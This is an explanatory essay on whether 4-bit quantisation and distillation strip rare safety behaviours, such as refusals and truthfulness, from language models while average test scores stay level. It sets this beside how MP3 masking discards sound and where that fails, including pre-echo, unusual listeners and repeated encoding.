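# Do Quantisation and Distillation Remove Rare Safety Behaviours from Language Models? A Comparison with Audio Masking

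## Compressed language models and the behaviours in question

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Developers usually evaluate a model with each weight stored in 16 bits, but many people run a smaller version. This may be a quantised copy, with every weight rounded to about 4 bits, or a distilled model, a smaller network trained to imitate the larger one. Both kinds of compression can leave scores on standard ability tests nearly unchanged. But behaviour that matters for safety and seldom comes up, such as refusing to help with a crime, may still be lost, and the standard tests may not reveal it. Audio formats such as MP3 raise a similar worry, since they discard sound that most listeners will not notice.

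A user can easily end up running a different version of a model from the one its developer evaluated. Ollama is a program that runs models on personal computers, and its documentation page *Importing a Model* gives a single command that turns a 16-bit model into a 4-bit one and explains how to share the result. According to Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, the chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party. Kaya adds that people who check such a copy at all usually check only its capability and assume its refusals are unaffected. The difference also matters for regulation, because the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly rely on documented evaluations. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, points out that a certificate that omits the tested model's precision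 may describe a different model from the one users have.

It is less clear how many people run such copies. Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, writes that almost every model with a broad audience is quantised, but gives no count. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) puts quantised derivatives at 4% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models. That figure leaves out the copies people make for themselves and the models that companies quantise on their own servers. Downloads are also a poor measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026) notes that one download can supply a large deployment, while automated pipelines inflate the totals. It is safe to say that many people use quantised models, but Ferrara's claim that almost every widely used model is quantised is his impression.

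### Rounding the weights, or training a student

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It combines the text so far with its weights through a long series of multiplications and additions to produce one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The probability of token *i* is exp(*zᵢ*) divided by the sum of exp(*zⱼ*) over all tokens *j*, where *zᵢ* is the logit of token *i*. The program picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

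A refusal is a sequence of such choices. Suppose that after a harmful request the logit for "I", as in "I can't help with that", is 5.0 and the logit for "Sure" is 4.0. The model is then about 2.7 times as likely to start with "I" as with "Sure". If a change to the weights reduces the difference between the logits by 0.3, "I" is still more likely, but a reduction of 1.1 makes "Sure" more likely.

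Quantisation changes the weights and leaves the training data and the prompts alone. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, replaces each weight *w* by

Q(*w*) = Δ · round(*w*/Δ)

where Δ is the rounding step, the distance between two neighbouring values that a quantised weight can take. With *b* bits there are 2^*b* such values: 256 at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits. If they have to cover the range from −0.8 to 0.8, the step is 1.6/256 = 0.00625 at 8 bits and 1.6/16 = 0.1 at 4 bits. Four made-up weights come out as follows.

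| Original weight | At 8 bits | Rounding error | At 4 bits | Rounding error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.66 | 0.6625 | +0.0025 | 0.7 | +0.04 |
| −0.32 | −0.31875 | +0.00125 | −0.3 | +0.02 |
| 0.13 | 0.13125 | +0.00125 | 0.1 | −0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0.0375 | −0.0025 | 0 | −0.04 |

Rounding changes a weight by at most half a step, but a step is sixteen times as wide at 4 bits as at 8. At 4 bits, the largest and smallest weights both change by 0.04, which alters the largest by 6% and rounds the smallest to zero.

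Real formats refine this. They set a separate step for each small group of weights, and storing the steps takes space: the main format in Kaya's experiments uses groups of 64, each with its own step and offset, which brings a nominal 4 bits to 4.5 bits per weight. Other formats keep some parts of the model at higher precision, and some methods consult calibration data, sample text that helps them judge which weights matter. The label on a file is therefore a loose guide to its contents. When Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, measured the stored weights of several builds, a "4-bit" copy of the model Qwen3.6-27B held 5.235 bits per weight and a "2-bit" copy 2.789. Across the mixed-precision builds the labels were off by 11 to 40%. (The essay by Ferrara gives the discrepancy as a factor of three to 14. This looks like a slip, since in *QuantiBias* those figures describe how far quantisation shrinks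 the weights from their original size.)

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Developers run a set of prompts, the transfer set, through the teacher, record the outputs, and adjust the student's weights until it gives similar outputs. They may record only the teacher's written answers, or its full probabilities for every next token. In the second case, training commonly minimises the average of Σ *p*(teacher) · log[*p*(teacher)/*p*(student)], which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The student usually has fewer weights, and they do not correspond one to one with the teacher's, so there is no rounding error to measure. The student's response to a harmful request comes from its own earlier training or from the transfer set. If no prompt in the transfer set leads the teacher to refuse, the student gets no example of a refusal from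 it. Developers can also quantise a distilled student.

### What counts as a safety behaviour

Refusal means declining a request that would cause harm if fulfilled, such as one for instructions to build a weapon. Testers send harmful requests either plainly or inside a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's refusals. A person or a second model then judges each reply. The judge has to read for content, because a reply can open with an apology and then comply. Kaya's judge therefore sorts replies into complying, partly complying, not complying and incoherent.

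Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A typical example is refusing to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer process. Refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests mean little separately, since a model that declines everything also refuses every harmful request. If a compressed copy refuses more of both kinds, it has become less useful without becoming better at telling them apart.

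Truthfulness covers giving the correct answer rather than a popular falsehood, and admitting ignorance rather than inventing an answer. The remaining behaviour is refraining from unprompted generalisations about groups of people. Ferrara quotes a prompt from a landlord whose tenants, some students and some middle-aged, are two months behind on rent. The landlord does not ask for a generalisation about either group, and a good answer does not include one. Multiple-choice tests of bias instead measure whether a model picks the unprejudiced option from those it is shown.

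### Three senses of "rare"

A language model's behaviour can be rare in at least three senses. The situations that call for it may seldom arise, as with refusing to help make a nerve agent, which most users never ask for. Few training steps may have reinforced it. Or the model may seldom produce it, whether or not the situation calls for it.

Refusing an overtly harmful request is rare in use but common in training, because developers train for it directly. Declining to volunteer a stereotype is nearly the reverse, since any open question about people may call for it, but in Ferrara's account it was never a direct target of training. Admitting ignorance could be rare only in the sense that the model seldom does it, if users often ask things it cannot answer and it nearly always guesses. Single tokens can also be seldom produced, and compression can stop a model from producing some of them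 at all. *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that 8-bit rounding of one small model's output layer made 550 of 2,550 Thai tokens unreachable without lowering the model's score on Thai reading comprehension.

Which sense of "rare" matters depends on how the compression works. Round-to-nearest quantisation takes only the weights as input, so how often users will call for a behaviour cannot affect the result. How often training reinforced the behaviour might, because training shaped the weights. In distillation, how often users call for a behaviour matters directly, because a transfer set drawn from ordinary conversations will contain few prompts that call for a refusal. A test score depends on how many of the test's items call for the behaviour, which is decided by whoever wrote the test.

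### Two claims to test apart

The hypothesis consists of two claims:

1. Compression damages rare behaviours more than common ones.
2. Average scores fail to show the damage.

"Damage" has to include changes in either direction, because refusing more harmless requests is also a loss. A drop of five percentage points in a copy's refusal rate for harmful requests is damage, but the first claim is comparative, so the drop supports it only if common behaviours, measured on the same copy, were damaged less.

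The second claim concerns aggregate metrics, which are single scores averaged over many test items, and part of it follows from arithmetic. If a share *s* of the items call for some behaviour, and compression changes the model's success rate on those items by *d*, the behaviour contributes *s* · *d* to the change in the average. Suppose 2 items in 1,000 call for the behaviour, and the original model passes both while the compressed model fails both. Those failures lower the average by 0.2 percentage points, which is easily mistaken for noise. If no item calls for the behaviour, losing it does not change the average.

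Averages also hide changes that cancel out. A test item is a flip if the compressed model's response is judged differently from the original's, and flips in opposite directions offset each other in the score. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives an example of two 4-bit versions of one model whose scores on a set of arithmetic problems differed by 0.58 points, although their results differed on 17.66% of the items. In 128 of 145 comparisons where a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its baseline, the two models got different items right. This is good evidence that equal averages do not mean equal behaviour, but it does not bear on the first claim, because the counts do not show whether the lost items were rarer than the gained ones.

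The first claim could also be true and the second false. A refusal rate is an aggregate metric, and if compression weakened refusals of every kind, a refusal test would show it even if mathematics scores stayed the same. The second claim is therefore strongest for tests of general ability and harder to defend for tests closer to the behaviour, though even a refusal rate can hide the loss of one unusual kind of refusal.

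Both claims have also been studied outside language models. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) compared image classifiers before and after pruning, which deletes weights. Overall accuracy stayed similar, but the classifiers' behaviour diverged considerably on a narrow subset of the images.

For language models, the nearest published statement of the first claim is an appendix to *QuantiBias* headed "Rarely-reinforced behaviors collapse first". Ferrara treats each behaviour as a direction in the space of all the weights, and assumes that the more often training reinforces a behaviour, the greater the variance λ of the weights along its direction. Rounding with step Δ adds error of about the same size in every direction. Relative to the signal, the error grows with Δ²/λ, so it is largest where λ is smallest, much as the weight of 0.04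 in the table was worst affected at 4 bits. The ordering follows if the assumption holds, but Ferrara presents the link between reinforcement and variance as a modelling claim, and the experiments do not test it because they do not measure how often training reinforced any behaviour. The main test of open-ended stereotyping also lacks a score for the 16-bit original, so it cannot show how far any copy has moved from the original.

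The comparison with audio is a way of posing the question. In masking, one sound raises the level at which a listener can hear another. *Neural Speech and Audio Coding* (2024) describes how a loud peak makes softer peaks near it less audible, which lets a codec be less accurate where listeners are unlikely to notice. A codec that suits the typical listener may fail an unusual one. The two claims to check come from treating the average test score like the typical listener and the rare behaviour like the unusual one. Facts about hearing are not evidence for either claim. The parallel is also incomplete, because a codec of this kind contains a model of hearing, whereas round-to-nearest contains no model of what users will notice.

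Seven literature searches in late 2026 found no work that applies masking to the loss of safety behaviours in quantised models. The searches did not cover distillation. The closest work is Conklin's essay *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, which compares language models to MP3, but the compression it discusses is training, which squeezes the internet's text into a set of weights. Two technical papers use related techniques for other purposes. *LLMCodec* (2026) uses video encoders to store a model's weights compactly. *Hearing's Blind Spots* (2026) explores whether masking can identify where a speech synthesiser could save computation, but did not find the expected advantage over simpler rules.

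## How audio codecs decide what listeners will not hear

A codec consists of an encoder, which turns sound into a compact file, and a decoder, which turns the file back into sound. A compact disc stores 44,100 16-bit samples per second for each of two channels, or about 1,411 kilobits per second. Karlheinz Brandenburg, one of MP3's main developers, wrote in *MP3 and AAC Explained* (1999) that the format works best at around 128 kilobits per second.

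Lossless compression alone cannot shrink audio as much as MP3 does. In their survey *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio*, Painter and Spanias (2000) put lossless methods at about 10 bits per sample, while MP3 at its best rate uses about 1.33. The rest of the saving comes from storing the sound less precisely wherever a model of human hearing predicts that listeners will not notice. Herre, Quackenbush and colleagues (2025) note in *Perceptual Audio Coding* that codecs built this way are now in virtually all computers, phones and digital radios.

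An MP3 encoder cuts the sound into frames of 1,152 samples, which last 24 milliseconds at 48,000 samples per second. For each frame it does four things:

1. It splits the sound by frequency.
2. It estimates how much noise each band of frequencies can take before a listener would hear it.
3. It rounds the values in each band, as coarsely as that estimate and the size of the file require.
4. It packs the rounded values into the file.

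### Splitting the sound

The encoder first passes the samples through 32 filters, each of which keeps one slice of the frequency range. A transform then divides each slice into 18, producing 576 values that each describe a range about 42 Hz wide. Splitting the sound this way lets the encoder store some frequencies more precisely than others. The split doesn't save space by itself, because the values replace the same number of samples, and the decoder can reverse it almost perfectly.

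The ear also splits sound by frequency. A sound sends a wave along the basilar membrane, a coiled strip in the inner ear, and the wave peaks at a place that depends on the sound's frequency. Sounds with similar frequencies stimulate nearly the same place, where a strong sound can stop the ear from detecting a weak one. A critical band is roughly the range of frequencies that the ear handles together in this way.

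Painter and Spanias describe two ways to measure the width of a critical band. In the first, an experimenter widens a band of noise while keeping its total level constant. Listeners hear the same loudness until the noise is wider than a critical band, then it sounds louder. In the second, the experimenter places a faint noise between two tones and moves the tones apart. The level at which a listener can just detect the noise stays constant while the tones are within one critical band of each other, then drops quickly.

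Critical bands are about 100 Hz wide up to 500 Hz, and about a fifth of their centre frequency above that. The band from 12,000 to 15,500 Hz is more than twenty times as wide as the one from 920 to 1,080 Hz. Eberhard Zwicker tabulated the widths in 1961. *Analytical expressions for critical band rate and critical bandwidth* (Zwicker and Terhardt, 1980) replaced the table with an equation that is accurate to within 10% and easier for a computer to use. On a rival scale, fitted to different masking experiments, the bands keep narrowing below 500 Hz, so the model's resolution at low frequencies depends on which measurements its designer uses.

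### Estimating the masking threshold

A sound can be inaudible because it is too faint or because another sound covers it. The absolute threshold of hearing is the lowest level at which a listener can detect a pure tone in silence. Engineers measure levels in decibels (dB), and each increase of 10 dB means ten times the power. A level of 0 dB is close to the threshold at around 4,000 Hz, where hearing is most sensitive, and 140 dB is painful.

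The absolute threshold of hearing is of limited use to a codec because the encoder has no information about how loudly anyone will play the file. Some designs assume that the smallest signal a 16-bit recording can hold will come out of the loudspeaker at about 0 dB. Brandenburg, Faller and colleagues (2013) report in *Perceptual Coding of High-Quality Digital Audio* that commercial encoders usually ignore the threshold curve and set a very low floor instead, since a listener can always turn up the volume.

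Codecs rely mostly on masking, in which a louder sound makes a quieter one inaudible. The strength of masking depends heavily on whether the louder sound is a tone or noise. In one experiment that Painter and Spanias cite, a narrow band of noise at 80 dB just masked a tone of 76 dB at the same frequency, a difference of 4 dB. In another, a tone at 80 dB masked noise only up to 56 dB, a difference of 24 dB. Because a codec adds noise, it must add much less to a tonal sound such as a flute than to a noise-like sound such as a cymbal.

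A likely reason is that noise varies in strength, so a faint tone added to it is hard to tell from its own fluctuations. A steady tone has no such fluctuations, so the wavering caused by a little added noise is easier to notice. *Noise power fluctuations and the masking of sine signals* (1988) links the level at which people detect a tone in noise to these fluctuations, and suggests that people could detect fainter tones if the noise were steadier. A patent, *Tonality for perceptual audio compression based on loudness uncertainty*, applies the same idea by using variation in amplitude to measure how tone-like a sound is.

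The explanation for this asymmetry is not settled. Painter and Spanias also report work by Hall that attributes it to the relative bandwidths of the two sounds. If Hall is right, the usual calculation, which considers only the energy of the louder sound, may fail when the noise has a wider bandwidth than the sound meant to mask it.

Masking also spreads to neighbouring bands. Codecs often model the spread as a triangle that falls by 25 dB per critical band towards lower frequencies and by only 10 dB per band towards higher ones. On that model, the 80 dB tone that masks noise up to 56 dB in its own band masks noise up to about 36 dB two bands higher, but only 6 dB two bands lower. The real slopes change with loudness, because the ear separates frequencies less sharply when sounds are loud, and some models account for this.

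Finally, a loud sound can mask fainter sounds that come just before or after it. Masking continues for 50 to 300 milliseconds after the loud sound stops, depending on the sound's strength and duration. Masking before the sound starts lasts only a millisecond or two according to Painter and Spanias, or up to 5 according to Brandenburg and colleagues. This earlier masking is much shorter than a frame, so rounding noise can become audible just before a drumbeat, a fault called pre-echo.

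An encoder has to combine all this into one number per band: the masking threshold. Johnston (1988), in *Transform Coding of Audio Signals Using Perceptual Noise Criteria*, describes a calculation that the model usually recommended for MP3 resembles closely. James Johnston, then at Bell Labs, first added up the energy in each critical band and spread it to the neighbouring bands. The next step measures how tone-like the sound is by its spectral flatness *F*, the geometric mean of the power spectrum divided by the arithmetic mean. In decibels, *F* is 0 for a perfectly flat, noisy spectrum and strongly negative for a pure tone. A tonality coefficient then runs from 0 for noise to 1 for a tone:

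α = min(*F*/−60, 1)

The threshold in band number *i* lies below the spread energy by an offset of

*Oᵢ* = α(14.5 + *i*) + (1 − α) · 5.5 dB

The band around 1,000 Hz is number 9, so its offset is 23.5 dB for a pure tone and 5.5 dB for noise, close to the 24 and 4 dB in the experiments above. Speech has a flatness of −20 to −30 dB, which puts it between a third and a half of the way from noise to tone. After correcting for the energy that the spreading step added, Johnston raised any threshold below the absolute threshold of hearing to that level.

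The encoder calculates the threshold from a short stretch of sound and applies it only to that stretch. Johnston's program recalculated it for every 64-millisecond block. MPEG Layer I, a simpler relative of MP3, reallocates bits every 384 samples, or 8 milliseconds at 48,000 samples per second (Baldussi, 1995, *Digital Audio*). An encoder may therefore describe a violin note coarsely while the cymbals are playing and finely a moment after they stop.

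### From the threshold to a number of bits

The signal-to-mask ratio is the level of the sound in a band minus the masking threshold there, both in decibels. The noise has to be at least that far below the sound to go unheard.

Quantisation in audio also means rounding values. As with weights, each extra bit halves the rounding step, which lowers the noise by 20 · log₁₀(2), or about 6 dB. With *b* bits, the noise is therefore about 6*b* dB below the signal, a first approximation that Cilano (1995) gives in *The Encoding Process*.

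Suppose the band around 1,000 Hz has a level of 70 dB and the frame's flatness is −42 dB, so α is 0.7. Ignoring the neighbouring bands, the offset is 0.7 · 23.5 + 0.3 · 5.5, or about 18 dB, so the threshold is 52 dB. The signal-to-mask ratio is 70 − 52 = 18 dB, and at 6 dB per bit the band needs roughly 3 bits per value instead of 16. With 2 bits the noise would be at 58 dB, where the model predicts a listener would hear it. With 16 bits it would be at −26 dB, which is 78 dB lower than necessary.

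The table adds two more made-up bands, one noisy and one so faint that a loud neighbour covers it.

| Band | Level of the sound | Masking threshold | Signal-to-mask ratio | Bits per value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairly tonal, around 1,000 Hz | 70 dB | 52 dB | 18 dB | 3 |
| Noisy | 60 dB | 54 dB | 6 dB | 1 |
| Faint, beside a loud band | 30 dB | 34 dB | −4 dB | 0 |

The encoder deletes the sound only in the last band. In the other two it keeps the sound and adds noise to it. Most of the space MP3 saves comes from storing audible sounds less precisely, though people often describe the format as removing sounds nobody can hear. Real music needs a similar mixture of deletion and added noise. In a frame of pop music that Painter and Spanias analyse, some parts of the spectrum need the noise to be more than 20 dB below the signal, others need a gap of less than 3 dB, and some high frequencies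 need no bits.

Encoders sometimes delete sound that is not masked. An encoder that runs out of bits may set some values to zero, usually at high frequencies. Many encoders also discard everything above a fixed limit, such as 16,000 Hz. Brandenburg recommends a fixed limit when bits are scarce, because a cut-off that moves from frame to frame sounds worse and because the bits improve the sound more at lower frequencies.

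### Rounding to fit the file

The file size is often fixed in advance, and meeting the masking thresholds may take more bits than the frame has. Layers I and II of the MPEG standard handle this by assigning each band a number of bits directly. An MP3 encoder controls the number indirectly by choosing how coarsely to round. It then applies Huffman coding, a lossless method that gives shorter codes to more common values, and the number of bits is known only after that.

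The usual encoder therefore searches for a solution with two nested loops. The inner loop rounds all the values in the block, counts the bits after Huffman coding, and repeats with coarser rounding until the total fits. The outer loop compares the noise in each band with the masking threshold. Where the noise is too strong, it changes that band's scale factor to make the rounding finer in that band alone. Finer rounding takes more bits, so the inner loop has to run again.

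The inner loop always finishes, if necessary by rounding every value to zero. The two loops together may not finish, because keeping the noise below the masking thresholds can require more bits than are available. The encoder then has to stop early and leave some noise above the threshold. To avoid this, developers adjust the hearing model for each bit rate, and Brandenburg accepts that the adjusted model may permit audible differences. At low bit rates, the "masking threshold" in an encoder therefore depends partly on the target file size. MP3 also has a bit reservoir, which lets the encoder save bits from frames that are easy to encode and use them for harder ones.

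The rounding itself is uneven. The decoder reconstructs each value as

*v* = *i*^(4/3) · *s*

where *i* is the whole number stored in the file and *s* comes from the scale factor. (Negative values work the same way with the sign reversed.) With *s* equal to 1, the values for *i* = 1 and *i* = 2 are 1 and 2.52, a gap of 1.52, while those for 10 and 11 are 21.5 and 24.5, a gap of about 2.9. Large values thus get larger errors, which suits masking, since a stronger sound can cover more noise.

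The file contains the whole numbers, the scale factors and a short header for each frame, but not the masking thresholds. The decoder needs no model of hearing. The MPEG standard specifies the decoder and the file format but leaves the encoder's design to its developer. A developer could omit the hearing model and still produce valid MP3 files. Brandenburg predicts that these would sound good for some recordings and very bad for many others.

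The ordinary signal-to-noise ratio is a poor measure of how well an encoder works, because moving noise to where the music covers it usually increases the total noise. Johnston notes that a recording with a remarkably low ratio can sound better than one with less noise that is easier to hear.

### Perceptual entropy

The same threshold gives an estimate of how far a recording can be compressed before the damage becomes audible. Johnston (1988) called this estimate perceptual entropy in *Estimation of perceptual entropy using noise masking criteria*. It is the minimum number of bits per sample needed to store the spectrum while keeping all the noise at or below the threshold.

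Suppose a band contains *k* frequency components and its threshold allows noise with total power *T*, so that each component can take *T*/*k*. The transform describes a component with two numbers. Rounding a number to multiples of Δ adds noise with an average power of Δ²/12, so the two together add Δ²/6. Setting this equal to *T*/*k* gives the coarsest rounding that the model allows:

Δ = √(6*T*/*k*)

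A number *x* then needs about

log₂(2 · |round(*x*/Δ)| + 1) bits

because the whole numbers from −|round(*x*/Δ)| to +|round(*x*/Δ)| have to be available. If *x* is three times Δ, there are seven possibilities, which take 2.8 bits. If *x* is less than half of Δ, it rounds to zero and takes no bits. Adding up the bits for all the numbers in a block and dividing by the number of samples gives that block's perceptual entropy.

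Johnston found a mean of 1.4 bits per sample and a peak of 2.1 for telephone speech. In a varied set of musical recordings with frequencies up to 15,000 Hz, Johnston found that only 1.8% of the values exceeded 2 bits and none exceeded 2.23. Surprisingly, unaccompanied singing and rock had high values, while piano and flute, which engineers considered hard to encode, did not.

A coder that uses fewer bits than the perceptual entropy has to round more coarsely somewhere, so some noise should become audible, provided the model of hearing used to calculate the entropy is accurate. The usual figure of about 2.1 bits per sample for CD-quality music is also a worst case taken from many blocks, and most blocks need less. That helps to explain how several coders could come close to transparency (listeners cannot tell the copy from the original) at around 1 bit per sample, as Painter and Spanias report.

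### Whose hearing the threshold describes

An encoder's masking threshold combines results from several groups of listeners, tested in different ways and in different decades.

Codecs often use a curve for the absolute threshold that goes back to results Harvey Fletcher published in 1940, from a survey of the hearing of typical Americans. Painter and Spanias write that the formula approximating this curve represents "a young listener with acute hearing". The critical bands come from tests of more than 50 people and describe an average listener. Many experiments since the 1930s have measured how noise masks a tone. Relatively few have measured how a tone masks noise, the case that matters most when a codec adds noise to a melody, and their results range from 21 to 28 dB.

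Painter and Spanias define the goal of audio coding as a copy that even a sensitive listener with "golden ears" cannot tell from the original. Comparing a codec's typical listener to an average test score therefore needs some care, because the codec's model of hearing is stricter than an average in at least one respect, the absolute threshold.

Most of the measurements behind a codec's model of hearing used one tone or one band of noise at a time, in a quiet room, whereas music contains many sounds at once. To handle this, the first of the two hearing models in the MPEG standard calculates a threshold for each tone and each band of noise separately and adds up their power, which assumes that masking combines in this way.

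People with normal hearing differ considerably. At a given frequency, a person's absolute threshold can be 20 dB above or below the mean and still count as normal. The amount of masking just before a loud sound depends on how much practice the listener has had. Johnston also found differences between listeners when screening volunteers for listening tests. The volunteers heard pairs of sounds, a pure tone and the same tone with noise 15.5 to 33.5 dB weaker, and had to pick the pure one. The first 19 gave results consistent with earlier masking experiments, but several were much better than average at telling the two apart. The encoder's formula uses the same offsets for every listener.

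## When the sound a codec discarded turns out to matter

An encoder uses masking thresholds to predict which sounds a typical listener won't hear when playing the file unaltered. That prediction can fail if the sound or the listener is unusual, if someone edits the file or compresses it again, or if a machine analyses it.

### Castanets and pre-echo

The best-known failure is pre-echo, noise heard before a sharp sound such as the click of a castanet. Each frequency value in the file describes a wave that lasts for an entire block of samples, so an error in that value adds noise to the whole block, including the part before the click.

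Erne's *Pre-Echo Distortion* gives an example with blocks of 2,048 samples, or about 43 milliseconds at 48,000 samples per second. A click contains so much energy that the hearing model permits coarse rounding for the whole block. If the click comes 36 milliseconds into the block, the rounding noise starts 36 milliseconds before it. Masking before a loud sound hides at most 5 milliseconds of that noise, so the listener hears about 31 milliseconds of noise in what should be silence. Masking lasts longer after the click and hides the noise that follows it.

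Many encoders look ahead for sudden rises in energy and switch to shorter blocks when they find one. Shorter blocks take more bits, so encoders use them only where necessary. They work poorly for speech because the vocal cords produce a pulse every few milliseconds. Noise that spreads across a block can make a voice sound reverberant, according to AudioLabs Erlangen's *Speech Reverberation Artifacts*. In 1996 Herre and Johnston proposed temporal noise shaping, which makes the noise rise and fall with the sound inside a block, and reported that it also works on speech.

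How badly a codec fails depends heavily on the sound. *Report on the MPEG-2 AAC Stereo Verification Tests* (Meares, Watanabe and Scheirer, 1998) describes a test of MP3, the older Layer II format and AAC, which was meant to succeed MP3. A small panel first searched 42 excerpts for the ten that the codecs handled worst. On castanets, the panel ranked distortion in time, which includes pre-echo, first among the faults of each of the eight codec settings it heard.

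Audio professionals then graded the ten excerpts from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). MP3 at 128 kilobits per second was statistically indistinguishable from the original on three excerpts, but its worst excerpt had a mean grade of 1.63. The best AAC setting at the same bit rate was statistically indistinguishable on eight, and its worst excerpt had a mean grade of 4.42. The encoders date from 1997 and the excerpts were chosen to be hard to encode, so these grades are poor evidence of how the codecs perform on ordinary music. But the file sizes were the same, so a shortage of bits alone cannot explain the MP3 failures.

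### Listeners with unusual hearing

All 31 listeners in that test worked in audio, but their grades differed widely. On average, the most critical listener graded the coded versions 1.22 points below the originals, and the least critical graded them 0.20 points below. Part of this gap may come from listeners using the scale differently. Listeners in the back row also noticed less than those in the middle, so Meares and colleagues left the back row out of the main analysis.

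Practice helps people hear coding faults. The UN telecommunications agency's standard BS.1116, *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (ITU, 2015), notes that training can turn some people with low initial ability into experts for the purposes of a test. Someone who has learned what pre-echo sounds like may therefore start to notice it in files that used to sound perfect.

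Skill does not always make much difference, though. *MUSICAM Listening Tests Report* (Grusec and Thibault) describes Canadian tests from 1990 and 1991 of the MUSICAM codec at 128 kilobits per second for each channel. That is twice the rate of the MP3 files above, which had 128 for both channels together. The listeners detected no significant difference from the original. Those with high scores on a test of musical ability were slightly more critical, but leaving those scores out of the analysis would not have changed any conclusion. Few of the listeners were experts at hearing coding faults, so the result is better evidence about interested amateurs and audio staff than about the most sensitive listeners.

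Hearing loss could make coding noise harder or easier to hear. It raises the absolute threshold, which hides some of the noise, but inner-ear damage also changes how well a person can separate frequencies, and codecs use masking data from people with normal hearing. Biberger and Ewert (2025), in *Audio Quality Perception of Hearing-Impaired Listeners in Complex Acoustic Environments*, compared how people with very mild and moderate hearing loss perceived several kinds of distortion. The two groups differed most when other sounds were present. The distortions did not come from a codec, so the study cannot show whether MP3 sounds better or worse to people with hearing loss. The result still suggests caution, because codecs rely on masking by other sounds.

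Hearing through a cochlear implant differs even more from the hearing that the codec models. An implant bypasses the basilar membrane and stimulates the auditory nerve directly, through about two dozen electrodes at most. How much one sound hides another depends on how the current spreads and on what the implant's processor passes on. Implant users receive much less detail about frequency, so they may miss faults that other people hear. But we can't reliably use a threshold derived from ordinary hearing to predict what they will notice.

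### Editing and repeated encoding

Masking only works while the louder sound is present. In the simple masking model described earlier, a tone at 80 dB masks noise up to about 36 dB two critical bands higher. Suppose an encoder leaves noise at 34 dB there, and a listener then turns the tone down by 20 dB with an equaliser. The tone now masks noise only up to about 16 dB, so the noise is 18 dB above the masking threshold. If an editor removes the tone, the noise is audible wherever it exceeds the absolute threshold.

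Broadcasters routinely edit and re-encode sound, so they have rules about discarding parts of it. ITU's *User requirements for audio coding systems for digital broadcasting* (2019) warns against saving bits on links between studios by merging channels at frequencies where people are bad at telling where a sound comes from. Engineers generally cannot separate the channels afterwards. The document also suggests that a higher bit rate could leave a margin for processing between encodings, but adds that nobody tested this when the recommended rates were set.

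Repeated encoding damages sound even if nobody edits it. Marston and Mason explained in a 2005 article for the European Broadcasting Union that the second encoder treats the noise from the first as part of the signal and may use it to mask more noise. Suppose five encoders each add independent noise exactly at the original masking threshold. The total noise then has five times the power, which is 10 · log₁₀(5), or about 7 dB, above the threshold, so it is audible even though no single encoder's noise exceeded the threshold.

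Listening tests also show that the damage accumulates. Sporer and Dick's *Audio Content and Subjective Evaluation* gives an example in which scores for up to ten passes through one codec ranged from 92 down to 40 out of 100. A compact disc copied once to a personal player may sound fine, but Free TV Australia's *Recommended bit rates for audio coding schemes* (2016) warns broadcasters that compressing the copy again may remove essential parts of the sound.

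At a higher bit rate, audio can go through a codec more times before listeners hear damage. Grusec and Thibault found that listeners could not hear the effect of up to four passes at 192 kilobits per second per channel followed by two at 128. The effect of five passes at 128 was "slightly annoying" on a glockenspiel excerpt and audible but not annoying on the other two excerpts.

Marston and Mason tested chains of five codecs like those a radio programme might pass through on its way to the listener. The total loss could be severe even where each stage degraded the sound only slightly. They also looked for pairs of codecs that clashed, making a chain sound worse than expected from each codec's separate performance, and found none. This means broadcasters need only choose good codecs, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Listeners at the five test sites used the rating scale so differently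 that one codec seemed to improve on the original, so the finding rests mostly on an automatic measure of quality.

### Machines and measurements

A program analyses a recording using the numbers in the file. It has no inner ear in which one sound can mask another, so noise that people cannot hear may still change its result.

*Adaptive Multi-Rate Compression Effects on Vowel Analysis* tested how a mobile-phone codec, AMR-WB, affects voice measurements at nine bit rates from 6.6 to 23.85 kilobits per second. The average error in pitch was close to zero. Shimmer, the small variation in loudness from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next, was wrong at every bit rate for men, women and children. Jitter, the matching variation in timing, had significant errors only at the lowest rates. Compression also distorted spectral measurements that speech recognisers often take as input. A phone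 recording may therefore be adequate for measuring a speaker's pitch but misleading for assessing a voice disorder from shimmer.

A harder case is the hidden code that some publishers put in each copy of a recording so that they can trace a leak. The code has to be inaudible, and codecs tend to discard inaudible detail. In tests reported in *Collusion-Resistant Audio Fingerprinting System in the Modulated Complex Lapped Transform Domain*, high-quality AAC compression reduced the detector's performance by about 12%. The loss can be smaller. *On a Key-Based Secured Audio Data-Hiding Scheme Robust to Volumetric Attack* reports that a median of about 3% of the hidden bits were wrong after AAC compression at 256 kilobits per second, a common rate for music sold online. Error-correcting codes can often repair that many errors.

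Animal recordings raise the same problem. *IoT-Based Bee Swarm Activity Acoustic Classification Using Deep Neural Networks* describes a system that uses MP3 to reduce the amount of data sent from hives to a server, where a neural network classifies the sound. MP3 keeps what people would hear, which may not include what distinguishes a swarming colony. It also cannot store anything above 24,000 Hz, so it loses many bat calls.

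### Testing with expert listeners

BS.1116 is the main listening test for faults so small that people miss them under ordinary conditions. The listener can switch freely between three versions of an excerpt. Version A is always the original. One of B and C is the original again, called the hidden reference, and the other is the coded copy. Neither the listener nor the experimenter knows which is which. The listener grades B and C on the five-point scale used above, and the result is the coded copy's grade minus the hidden reference's.

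This also identifies listeners who are guessing. Listeners who cannot hear the fault will mark down the original about as often as the copy, so the differences between their scores for the two average near zero, and the analyst may exclude them. The standard forbids excluding people merely because they disagree with the rest of the panel, which protects any listener who hears something the others miss.

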